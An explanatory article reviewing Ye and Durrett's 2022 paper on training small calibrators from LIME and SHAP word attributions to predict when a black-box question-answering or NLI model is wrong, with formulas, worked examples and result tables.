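# Xi Ye and Greg Durrett on using explanations to predict when a black-box model is wrong

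## The problem of knowing which answers to trust on new data

*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, by Xi Ye and Greg Durrett, then both at the University of Texas at Austin, is about predicting when a language model's answer is wrong. It appeared in the proceedings of the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Dublin. Ye and Durrett ask whether knowing which input words drove an answer helps predict whether the answer is correct. They conclude that it does, although the benefit in their experiments ranged from large to barely noticeable, depending on the dataset.

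Ye and Durrett consider a user who can send inputs to a black-box model and read its outputs and probabilities, but cannot see or change its parameters. The model was trained on one kind of text, such as Wikipedia passages, and now has to handle another, such as trivia questions with web snippets. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data in use a domain shift. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples from the new domain, but the user cannot do this with a black box. The user does have about 500 examples from the new domain with known right answers, and can return no answer when the model's answer looks doubtful. Ye and Durrett use the 500 examples to train a calibrator, a second, small model that scores how likely the first model's answer is to be correct.

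Unlike other calibrators, theirs takes feature attributions as input. A feature attribution is a number for each input word that measures how much the word contributed to the model's answer. Ye and Durrett estimate these numbers with LIME and SHAP, two methods that mask words and track how the output changes. They test the calibrator on two tasks. In extractive question answering, the model answers a question by copying a span from a given passage. In natural language inference (NLI), it decides whether one sentence follows from another, as "someone is making music" follows from "a man is playing the cello".

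The models in those experiments are several generations old, but people still face the same problem. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, also train small classifiers to predict whether a black-box model has answered correctly. They point out that hardly anyone deploys a model without testing it on labelled examples, so the data for such a classifier usually already exists. Ye and Durrett's user could read the model's probabilities, but the chat interfaces of the leading models now hide them, according to Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*.

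### Two meanings of calibration

In most of the machine-learning literature, a model is calibrated if, for every p, the answers it gives with confidence p have probability p of being correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of their day were overconfident, and that temperature scaling corrected much of this. The method divides the model's raw scores by a single constant fitted on held-out data, which softens the probabilities without changing the chosen answers.

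Durrett had already worked on calibration in this sense. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) measured the calibration error of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on familiar and unfamiliar data. On NLI, the error rose from 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points when the test sentences came from a different collection than the training sentences. On a task of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, it rose from 1.8 to 11.9.

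The 2022 paper uses "calibration" differently, as Ye and Durrett explain in a footnote. For them, calibrating a model means classifying each of its answers as right or wrong. A system can do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, if a model is right half the time and every answer is given a confidence of 0.5, the confidence matches the model's accuracy exactly but doesn't help identify the errors. Mbacke and colleagues make the same point with a constant classifier.

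Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found the reverse case in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, which asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis. Across the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, the average estimate was 61.7%, but the model settled only nine (10.3%). In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. A mathematician could therefore not trust the percentages themselves but could still use them to decide which problem to try first. Nine successes are limited evidence for the 71% figure, and the model chose the problems itself, but the difference between how well the estimates matched the success rate and how well they ranked the problems is far too large to be due to chance in the sample.

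### Scoring a system that may decline to answer

In selective prediction, a system may abstain from answering. It scores each possible answer and gives only those that score above a threshold the user sets. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and, if the scores reflect how likely answers are to be correct, also raises the error rate among the answers given.

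Suppose a model has answered four questions, two of them correctly. The user releases the answers one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and after each one records the accuracy of all the answers released so far.

| Coverage | Accuracy if the right answers rank first | Accuracy if they rank last |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
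| Average | 79% | 21% |

Both columns show the same model and the same four answers, and only the order differs. The coverage AUC is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which the averages in the last row approximate. Ye and Durrett use it for question answering, but they plot F1 instead of plain accuracy. F1 gives partial credit when the copied span overlaps the reference answer. Only the order of the scores affects the coverage AUC, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, even though it would ruin calibration in the first sense.

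Even a perfect ranking cannot score 100 if the model makes errors, because full coverage includes the wrong answers. For a large test set and a model with accuracy a, the maximum score is a(1 − ln a), because accuracy stays at 1 until all the right answers are included, at coverage a, and then equals a divided by the coverage. A model that is right half the time can therefore score at most about 85, and the maximum in the toy case is a little lower because it has only four answers. A random ranking scores about a, so a model with 80% accuracy and randomly ordered answers scores around 80, more than the perfect ranking in the table. Because the score depends on the model's accuracy as well as the ranking, calibrators can be meaningfully compared only on the same model and test data.

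### Overconfidence under domain shift

The simplest score is the model's own probability for its answer, a baseline known as MaxProb. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested it on a BERT model trained for extractive question answering on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each test set was half SQuAD and half one of five other datasets. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and between 18% and 48% of the others. Its probabilities fell on the unfamiliar questions, but by too little. An answer with a probability of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% of the time if it came from elsewhere. (The first figure is high partly because SQuAD accepts several answers at test time but shows the model only one in training.) When the questions are mixed, MaxProb can therefore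 give the same score to an answer that is probably right and one that is probably wrong, and no single threshold can separate them.

Kamath and colleagues' remedy was a calibrator with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer, and the model's top five probabilities. It is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one other dataset, then tested it on a mixture that included a dataset it had never seen. At a required accuracy of 80%, MaxProb could answer 48% of the questions and the calibrator 56%. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone could answer 54%, so adding questions from another dataset helped somewhat, even though it wasn't the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. A perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. Passage length mattered most among the inputs other than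 the probabilities. Without it, the calibrator could answer only 52% of the questions. One likely reason is that passage lengths differ between datasets, so length helps indicate which dataset a question came from.

Two of their other results matter for Ye and Durrett's user, who has only a black-box model. The calibrator was almost no better than MaxProb when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. When the developer had examples from the test domain, retraining the question-answering model on them and using MaxProb worked better than training a calibrator, but someone with a black box can't retrain the model. The first result is more worrying, because Ye and Durrett's main experiments use test questions only from the new domain, where passage length is no longer very informative.

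Other researchers have also found these simple calibrators less dependable than one would expect from the headline figure. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared several methods on 17 datasets and found that none consistently beat MaxProb. All of them did worse on adversarial test sets, which are designed to make models fail. However, Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data, while Kamath and colleagues considered it crucial to include some unfamiliar data.

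The problem persists with newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six laboratories, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A provisional re-marking removed some of the supposed errors and lowered that share to about half. Learned selectors also still transfer poorly to new data. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues trained one to vet the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model. On the dataset it was trained on, the selector raised coverage from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, under a scoring rule that penalises mistakes, it did worse than never answering.

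### From attributions to predictions about behaviour

Probabilities and lengths don't show how a model arrived at its answer. The idea that attributions might provide this information came out of an earlier project, *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021), which examined whether attributions accurately reflect how a model behaves. If a method marks a word as important, a reader will assume that changing the word could change the answer, and anyone can test that assumption by making the change.

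One of their examples comes from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. A RoBERTa model correctly answered yes when asked whether two films are both documentaries, and two attribution methods highlighted the word "documentary" in both descriptions. The model still answered yes when Ye and colleagues replaced either instance, or both, with "romance", even though the highlights suggest that it had compared the two descriptions.

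To test this kind of check, they took 50 yes/no questions, wrote edited versions with different facts to make sets of four examples, and recorded whether the model's answer ever changed within each set. They then tried to predict this from the attributions on the original example alone. They added up the attribution on the words that state the property in question and predicted a change if the sum exceeded a threshold. Their own method, which attributes the answer to pairs of words through the model's attention links (the connections through which a transformer passes information between words), predicted correctly for 84% of the sets. The best word-level methods, including LIME and SHAP, reached 72%, and the model's confidence reached 64%.

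These figures overstate how well every method works, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same sets. With only 50 sets, the gap between 84% and 72% is six questions. However, the methods rank in the same order on a measure that does not depend on the threshold. On this measure, where guessing scores 50, the pairwise method scored 88, the best word-level method 75 and confidence 50.

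A larger test used adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to the passage. For each of 276 sets, the researchers tried to predict whether the model would withstand every attack on the question. They added up the attributions on the question's proper nouns and numbers, such as "Florida", "Super Bowl" and "50" in a question about a stadium, reasoning that a model that attends to all of them should not take its answer from a sentence about something else. The pairwise method was right for 70.0% of the sets, the best word-level method for 67.7% and confidence for 58.3%.

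LIME's result matters most to a black-box user, because LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, while the pairwise method needs its attention and gradients. LIME was the best word-level method on this test. It scored only slightly lower than the pairwise method and still beat the model's own confidence by more than nine points. The 2022 calibrator uses many sums like the one over proper nouns in the question. In 2021 Ye and colleagues fixed the rule by hand and learned only the threshold from data, because they wanted to compare attribution methods rather than build the best possible error detector.

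Ye and colleagues also found that shuffling the paragraphs in a passage often changed the model's answer, and none of the attribution methods showed any sign of this. They suspected that the model had learned this sensitivity to order from its training data, where the answer tends to be in the first paragraph. An attribution can show that a word mattered without showing that its position was the reason, so a calibrator that relies on attributions would presumably miss this too.

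## Building a calibrator from explanations

To build the 2022 calibrator, the user runs the black-box model on the 500 labelled examples and computes attributions for each answer. The user then adds up the attributions for each kind of word, not just a few kinds chosen by hand, and trains a classifier to predict from these sums whether the answer is right. For a new question, the user computes the sums again and uses the classifier's score instead of the model's own probability as the measure of confidence, without changing the answer.

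### Estimating attributions by masking words

To get the attributions, Ye and Durrett replace some of the input's words with a mask, a placeholder without content, and run the black-box model on the result. They repeat this for many different selections of words, then fit a linear model that predicts the black-box model's output from which words were visible. A word's attribution is its weight in the linear model.

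In symbols, the input x has n words, x₁ to xₙ. A list z of n zeros and ones records which words are visible, with zᵢ = 1 if word i is visible and zᵢ = 0 if a mask covers it. The masked input is hₓ(z), and f(hₓ(z)) is the model's output on it, such as the probability of the answer it originally gave. The linear model is

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where φᵢ is the attribution of word i and φ₀ is the estimated output when masks cover everything. The fitting procedure chooses the φ values that minimise

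Σ πₓ(z) · [f(hₓ(z)) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the masked inputs that the user has tried. The squared bracket is the linear model's error on one of them. The kernel, πₓ(z), sets how much that error counts, and Ω(g) is a penalty on large attributions. A positive φᵢ means that seeing word i makes the model more likely to give its answer, and a negative one means the opposite.

A user could try all 1,024 possible maskings of a ten-word input, but a 150-word passage has more than 10⁴⁵, so in practice the user tries only a sample of them.

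### How LIME and SHAP weight the masked inputs

LIME and SHAP both fit this linear model, but with different kernels. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to describe how a model behaves close to the actual input, so a masked input counts for more if it keeps more of the words. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the formula in LIME's standard software. If k of the n words are visible, the weight is exp(−(1 − √(k/n))² / 2ν²), where the width ν is 0.25 by default. (Ye and Durrett's appendix prints LIME's formula without squaring the distance, but the original paper and the software both square it.)

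SHAP's kernel comes from game theory. Shapley values divide a payoff among players according to what each adds to the groups they could join. Here the players are words and the payoff is the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that the regression returns Shapley values if Ω is zero and the weight is (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. For an input of ten words, the two formulas give these weights:

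| Visible words | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.0125 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful. An input with one visible word counts about a twentieth as much as an input with five in LIME, but 70 times as much in SHAP. Part of SHAP's ratio arises because there are 252 ways to keep five words and only ten ways to keep one. But even as a group, the one-word inputs have nearly three times the total weight of the five-word inputs.

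A two-word input with invented outputs shows what difference this makes. Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.1 with both words masked, 0.3 with only the first visible, 0.2 with only the second visible, and 0.8 with both visible. Revealing the first word adds 0.2 if the second is hidden and 0.6 if it is visible, so the first word's Shapley value is the average, 0.4. For the second word, the increases are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference in probability between the full and the fully masked input. SHAP guarantees this because it gives those two inputs infinite weight, so the linear model must match them exactly. LIME's kernel gives the fully masked input almost no weight. Fitting the same four outputs with LIME's weights yields about 0.6 for the first word and 0.5 for the second, which is how much masking each word alone lowers the probability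 from its value on the full input.

Ye and Durrett suspect that SHAP's weighting is poorly suited to question answering. They note that it works well on tabular data, but that a passage with nearly every word masked may not be a meaningful input. More recent work supports the general concern. Heavily masked inputs often look unlike anything in a model's training data, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how this distorts the model's predictions and therefore the attributions. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that models give unreliable probabilities on such inputs, and corrected them with a separate temperature for each level of masking, but they tested only tables and images, not text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) proposes replacing masked words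 with fluent text.

LIME's results depend on the kernel width, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the attribution of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it. This is a serious problem for someone using attributions to learn how a model works, but a smaller one for a calibrator, which only needs attributions to differ between right and wrong answers. The labelled examples show whether they do.

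### From attributions to features

A classifier can't use the attributions directly, because every input has different words and a different length. Five hundred examples are also too few to learn what it means for a model to rely on "Tesla" or "Chicago" in particular. Ye and Durrett therefore label each word with properties and add up the attributions under each label. The feature for a property v is

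F(v, x, φ) = Σᵢ 1{v ∈ V(xᵢ)} · φᵢ

where V(xᵢ) is the set of properties of word i, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The formula adds up the attributions of all the words that have property v and ignores the rest.

In question answering, one group of properties records whether a word belongs to the question, the passage (which Ye and Durrett call the context) or the answer. Another combines this with the word's part of speech, as in "proper noun in the question". An automatic tagger assigns the parts of speech, and Ye and Durrett merge closely related tags, such as the different verb forms, leaving 25 tags. In NLI, a word belongs to the premise or to the hypothesis, the sentence that may or may not follow from the premise. Here the combined properties also record whether the word appears in both sentences, because such overlap is known to sway models'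 predictions.

The calibrator also receives the number of words with each property and some basic information about the prediction. For question answering, this information is the seven inputs of the Kamath baseline. For NLI, it is the probabilities of entailment and contradiction, which together determine the probability of the remaining label, neutral.

| Features | Question answering | NLI |
|---|---|---|
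| Properties | 3 + 3 × 25 = 78 | 2 + 2 × 25 × 2 = 102 |
| Attribution sums | 78 | 102 |
| Word counts | 78 | 102 |
| Basic information | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 163 | 206 |

Without the attribution sums, 85 features remain for question answering and 104 for NLI. These make up the BowProp baseline, so comparing the full calibrator with it shows what the attributions add. The counts are also useful alongside the sums, since a total of 0.3 from one name means something different than the same total from ten.

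Adding up attributions loses information. If a question contains three names, the sum does not show which of them mattered, and a positive attribution can cancel a negative one.

### A worked example

One of Ye and Durrett's test sets is adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Jia and Liang's program writes a misleading sentence by replacing names and numbers in the question with similar ones and some other words with their opposites, inventing an answer of the right type, and combining the altered question and answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar. One question is which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880. The answer in the passage is Prague, and the misleading sentence is about someone called Tadakatsu, who moved to Chicago in 1881.

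This example pairs a shortened version of that question, "Where did Tesla move in 1880?", with a made-up one, "Where did Einstein move in 1914?". The passage for the second question gives the right answer, Berlin, and ends with a sentence about a man called Hermann moving to Chicago in 1915. In this hypothetical case, the model answers "Prague" to the first question and "Chicago" to the second, each with a probability of 0.85. The attributions below are also invented.

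| Word in the question | Part of speech | Tesla question (right) | Einstein question (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | question word | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| did | verb | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Tesla / Einstein | proper noun | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| move | verb | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| in | preposition | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1880 / 1914 | number | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Adding these up by property gives the features for the question:

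| Property | Word count in each question | Sum, Tesla question | Sum, Einstein question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word in the question | 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Proper noun in the question | 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Verb in the question | 2 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Number in the question | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Question word in the question | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Preposition in the question | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The word counts and probabilities are identical, so neither MaxProb nor the counts for the question can separate the two answers, but the attribution sums can. In the Einstein case the model relied mostly on "move", which fits both the true sentence and the misleading one. The name and the year had little influence, though only they show which sentence answers the question. One would expect this if the answer came from the misleading sentence. Masking "Einstein" does little to the probability of "Chicago"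 because the sentence about Chicago never mentions him.

Ye and Durrett say that attribution to names is a useful feature on adversarial SQuAD because the misleading sentences typically contain the wrong names. It is a less reliable sign elsewhere. If a passage mentions only one person who moved anywhere, a model can ignore the name and still answer correctly. So it makes sense to learn the calibrator's rules from examples in the new domain rather than fix them in advance.

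### Training the forest and paying for the queries

The user labels each of the 500 training examples 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, then trains a random forest to predict the label from the features. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the attribution to proper nouns in the question exceeds 0.1, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The forest averages these estimates. Unlike the single thresholds of 2021, trees can combine conditions. For example, a tree can count low attribution to proper nouns against an answer only when the passage contains many of them. In the worked example, a forest might give "Prague" a score of 0.8 and "Chicago" 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would return "Prague" and withhold "Chicago".

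Ye and Durrett chose the size of each forest by training on 400 examples and checking the results on another 100. They tried forests of 200 to 500 trees, each up to 20 tests deep. For question answering, they settled on 300 trees for both LimeCal and ShapCal.

Training the forest takes little compute, but computing the attributions takes many queries to the model. Ye and Durrett run the model on 2,048 masked versions of each question, or about a million queries for 500 training examples. Every new question needs another 2,048 queries before the system can decide whether to release the answer, so 10,000 questions take about 20 million. NLI inputs are shorter and need about 512 queries each, or roughly 256,000 for the training set. The BowProp baseline needs none of these extra queries. Ye and Durrett acknowledge the number of queries as a limitation and suggest that the method suits users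 who pay for access to a model rather than for each query.

### Scoring explanations that the model writes

Explanations are easier to obtain from language models that can write them along with their answers. Ye and Durrett (2022) studied this approach in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later the same year. They prompted models with a few solved examples, each with a written explanation, so that the models would also explain their answers to new questions. They mainly used OpenAI's InstructGPT, the most capable model available when they ran most of their experiments.

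Ye and Durrett judged the explanations by two standards. An explanation is factual if the input supports it, and consistent if the answer follows from it. Factuality was better at predicting whether the answer was right. They tested this first on synthetic puzzles, in which the model reads eight short sentences such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", then says who hangs out with a student. When InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, 89.6% of cases had either a factual explanation and a right answer or a nonfactual explanation and a wrong answer. Consistency matched correctness in only 57.2% of cases, because the model nearly always gave an explanation consistent with its answer.

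On these puzzles a program can check whether an explanation is factual by looking for each of its sentences in the input. Ye and Durrett took the first of InstructGPT's five most probable answers that had a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. (Their results table gives the starting accuracy as 54.8%, which would make the gain 20 points instead of 22.) Here the explanations changed which answer the system gave, whereas LimeCal and ShapCal only score the answer the model has already chosen.

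Ordinary text rarely allows an exact check, so Ye and Durrett approximate factuality by word overlap. In their adversarial version of HotpotQA, each explanation has two sentences and each question comes with four paragraphs. The score of a sentence is the largest share of its words that appear in any one paragraph. The explanation's score, v, is the lower of the two sentence scores, since one false sentence makes the whole explanation nonfactual. For E-SNLI, an NLI dataset with explanations written by people, v is the share of the explanation's words that appear in the premise.

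A small linear model then combines v with the model's probabilities:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p is the list of probabilities the model gives the possible labels, or the single probability of its answer in question answering. [p; v] is that list with v appended. W is a table of weights and b a list of constants, both learned from labelled examples. The softmax function turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1, and these are the adjusted probabilities, p̂. With three labels, there are only 15 numbers to learn, so this calibrator can be trained on far fewer examples than the forest. Most of those examples need only the right answer, not an explanation written by a person.

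In NLI the adjustment can change which label is most probable, so Ye and Durrett measured accuracy. With 128 labelled examples, 32 of them with explanations, InstructGPT reached 68.5% on E-SNLI when the adjustment used v, 65.4% when it did not, and 59.4% with no adjustment. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from adjusting the probabilities without v, and one-third from the explanations. With only 32 labels, v made almost no difference (64.2% with it and 64.4% without). The three-point gap at 128 labels is only about eight of the 250 test examples, although the version with v was ahead at each of the three larger training sizes.

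On adversarial HotpotQA, the calibrator changes only the order of the answers. With 64 labelled examples, six of them with explanations, the coverage AUC, computed here with accuracy instead of F1, rose from 64.4 to 68.8. InstructGPT got about 58% of the questions right with this kind of prompt, so a random order would score around 58 and a perfect one around 90. The calibrator improved a weak ranking but left it far from perfect. The gain must come from v, because rescaling a single probability cannot reorder the answers. Prompting without explanations scored 59.6, 9.2 points below the calibrator, partly because the model answered fewer questions correctly.

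Word overlap is a crude test of truth, as Ye and Durrett admit. In one of their examples, InstructGPT wrote in its explanation that the manga series *Seito Shokun!* has 64 chapters, but the number in the relevant paragraph was 24. In a simple word count, three of the five words in "Seito Shokun has 64 chapters" appear in that paragraph. With the right number it would be four, so the error that makes the answer wrong lowers the explanation's score by only a fifth of the maximum.

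When InstructGPT explained before answering on adversarial HotpotQA, 91% of its explanations were consistent with the answer, but only 80% were factual. Ye and Durrett warn that flawed explanations can still be grammatical and look convincing, and so may lead users to believe wrong answers. They advise caution about showing these explanations to users, even though a calibrator can use them to help predict when the model is wrong.

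## Testing the calibrator on new domains

Ye and Durrett tested their calibrator on five datasets that differ from their models' training data. Three are question-answering datasets and two are closer to NLI. For each dataset, they trained the calibrator on 500 random examples and tested it on the rest. They averaged the results over 20 random splits.

### Results on question answering

The question-answering model is a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD. Its answers average 92.2 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions, but only 68.0 on adversarial SQuAD, 62.1 on TriviaQA and 66.3 on HotpotQA. Adversarial SQuAD has a misleading sentence at the end of each passage, and Ye and Durrett left out the questions whose passages Jia and Liang's program had not changed. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with web snippets. HotpotQA, like SQuAD, uses Wikipedia passages. Its questions are meant to require several steps of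 reasoning, but many don't. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that models incapable of such reasoning could still solve many of them. The TriviaQA and HotpotQA data come from a competition on handling unfamiliar data, described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019).

Comparing LimeCal with BowProp shows whether explanations help, because LimeCal has the same inputs plus the attributions, so any advantage must come from the attributions. LimeCal could beat MaxProb simply because it has 500 labelled examples, and it could beat the Kamath baseline because of the word counts, for example if questions with many names tend to be harder.

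The table gives the coverage AUC for each method. The first row is the model's average F1, which is roughly what a random ranking would score.

| Ranking method | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| MaxProb | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Kamath baseline | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| BowProp | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| ShapCal | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
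| LimeCal | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| LimeCal minus BowProp | 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Attributions improve the ranking on all three datasets, but the improvement is large only on adversarial SQuAD. If the system answers only the quarter of adversarial questions with the highest scores, its answers average 72.4 F1 with MaxProb, 82.9 with BowProp and 92.3 with LimeCal. The LimeCal result is about as good as the model's average on ordinary SQuAD. On TriviaQA, the highest-scoring quarter averages 84.2 F1 with BowProp and 85.4 with LimeCal.

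Ye and Durrett emphasise the gains of 7.1, 2.1 and 1.4 points over the Kamath baseline. On TriviaQA, about half of the gain comes from the word counts, since BowProp already beats that baseline by a point.

None of these rankings is close to perfect. The formula for the maximum score, a(1 − ln a), where a is the average F1, gives about 94 for adversarial SQuAD, 92 for TriviaQA and 94 for HotpotQA. The true limits are somewhat lower because F1 gives partial credit. LimeCal closes more than half the gap between MaxProb and the formula's limit on adversarial SQuAD, but only about a seventh on the other two datasets.

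The published tables give averages without the spread across the 20 splits, so they don't show how often a single calibrator would achieve a one-point gain. LimeCal did beat BowProp on all five datasets at each of the three training sizes Ye and Durrett tried, although those 15 comparisons reuse much of the same data.

### Why the adversarial set is different

On adversarial SQuAD, MaxProb scores only three points higher than a random ordering, so the model's probability is a very weak indicator of whether the misleading sentence has caused a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, MaxProb is almost 15 points better than random, so a calibrator has less room to improve on it.

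The errors on adversarial SQuAD also tend to have the same cause. Jia and Liang looked at cases where the added sentence had turned a model's right answer into a wrong one. Across four older models, 96.6% of these wrong answers came from the added sentence. In 75 of 100 such failures by one of the models, the added sentence contained a changed name. A calibrator can catch many such errors by checking how much the names in the question influenced the answer.

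The calibrators' most important features fit this explanation. On adversarial SQuAD, attribution to proper nouns in the question ranks first and attribution to verbs in the passage ranks second, both ahead of the model's probability. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the model's probability ranks first. Attributions to proper nouns and question words are still among the top five features on both datasets, so these calibrators use the explanations but gain less from them.

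Marking errors may also limit what any calibrator can achieve on these two datasets. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 TriviaQA answers that their calibrator confidently accepted but the marking scheme counted as wrong. In 62 of them, the answer was a valid alternative or began or ended at a slightly different point from the reference. The figure for HotpotQA was 34. Kamath and colleagues used a different model and calibrator, and their exact matching is stricter than F1, but some of the "errors" in Ye and Durrett's data are probably also acceptable answers.

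### The problem with two-label tasks

For NLI, Ye and Durrett used a RoBERTa trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The model gets 87.7% of new MNLI pairs right. They tested it on QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and on MRPC, where it must decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. Both tasks have only two labels, so Ye and Durrett merged contradiction and neutral into "not entailment".

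The model is right about half the time on QNLI, no better than guessing, and 57% of the time on MRPC, where always giving the more common label would be right 65% of the time. The table shows how often each calibrator correctly judged whether the model's answer was right. The last row is for a new RoBERTa model that Ye and Durrett fine-tuned on the same 500 examples to do the task itself.

| Method | QNLI accuracy (%) | MRPC accuracy (%) |
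|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 50.5 | 57.0 |
| Calibrator with label probabilities only | 56.7 | 71.5 |
| BowProp | 74.0 | 71.8 |
| ShapCal | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| LimeCal | 75.0 | 73.6 |
| New RoBERTa fine-tuned on the task | 81.2 | 79.8 |

LimeCal is the best calibrator on both tasks, beating BowProp by 1.0 and 1.8 points. But with two labels, judging whether an answer is right amounts to solving the task. If the model predicts "entailment" and the calibrator marks that as wrong, the calibrator in effect predicts "not entailment". Ye and Durrett use this equivalence to justify measuring the calibrators by ordinary classification accuracy.

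The equivalence also makes the results harder to interpret, because a calibrator can score well without learning anything about how the model works. On QNLI, a sentence that shares many nouns with the question seems more likely to contain the answer. A forest could guess the right label from the number of shared nouns and predict that the model was wrong whenever its answer differed from that guess. The QNLI results suggest something like this happened. The model's probabilities alone gave 56.7%, and adding word counts raised this to 74.0%. Even in LimeCal, counts of shared nouns are the second and third most important features.

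The extra points from attributions might have the same source. How strongly a shared noun influenced the model could help predict the right label, whether or not it helps predict the model's reliability. Question answering largely avoids this problem, because knowing that "Chicago" is wrong does not identify which of the many other spans in the passage is right. The question-answering results are therefore better evidence that attributions help detect errors.

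A more practical objection is that, on these two tasks, a user could do better by ignoring the black box and training a new RoBERTa on 500 examples. This method, in the last row of the table, scores about six points higher than LimeCal. Ye and Durrett group it with methods that require access to a model's internals, but anyone can download RoBERTa and train it without access to the black box. The same approach fails on question answering, where it averages only 42.0 F1 on adversarial SQuAD and 34.8 on TriviaQA.

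### Fewer examples and other domains

Attributions are still useful with less training data. With only 100 labelled examples, LimeCal scored 78.7 on adversarial SQuAD, more than BowProp did with 500. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, BowProp and the Kamath baseline did worse than MaxProb with 100 examples. LimeCal beat MaxProb, but only by 0.5 and 0.8 points.

Ye and Durrett also tested calibrators on datasets they weren't trained on. If a calibrator transfers well, the user doesn't have to label new examples for every domain. The coverage AUCs were as follows.

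| Trained on | Tested on | MaxProb | Kamath baseline | BowProp | LimeCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| TriviaQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| HotpotQA | Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.8 |

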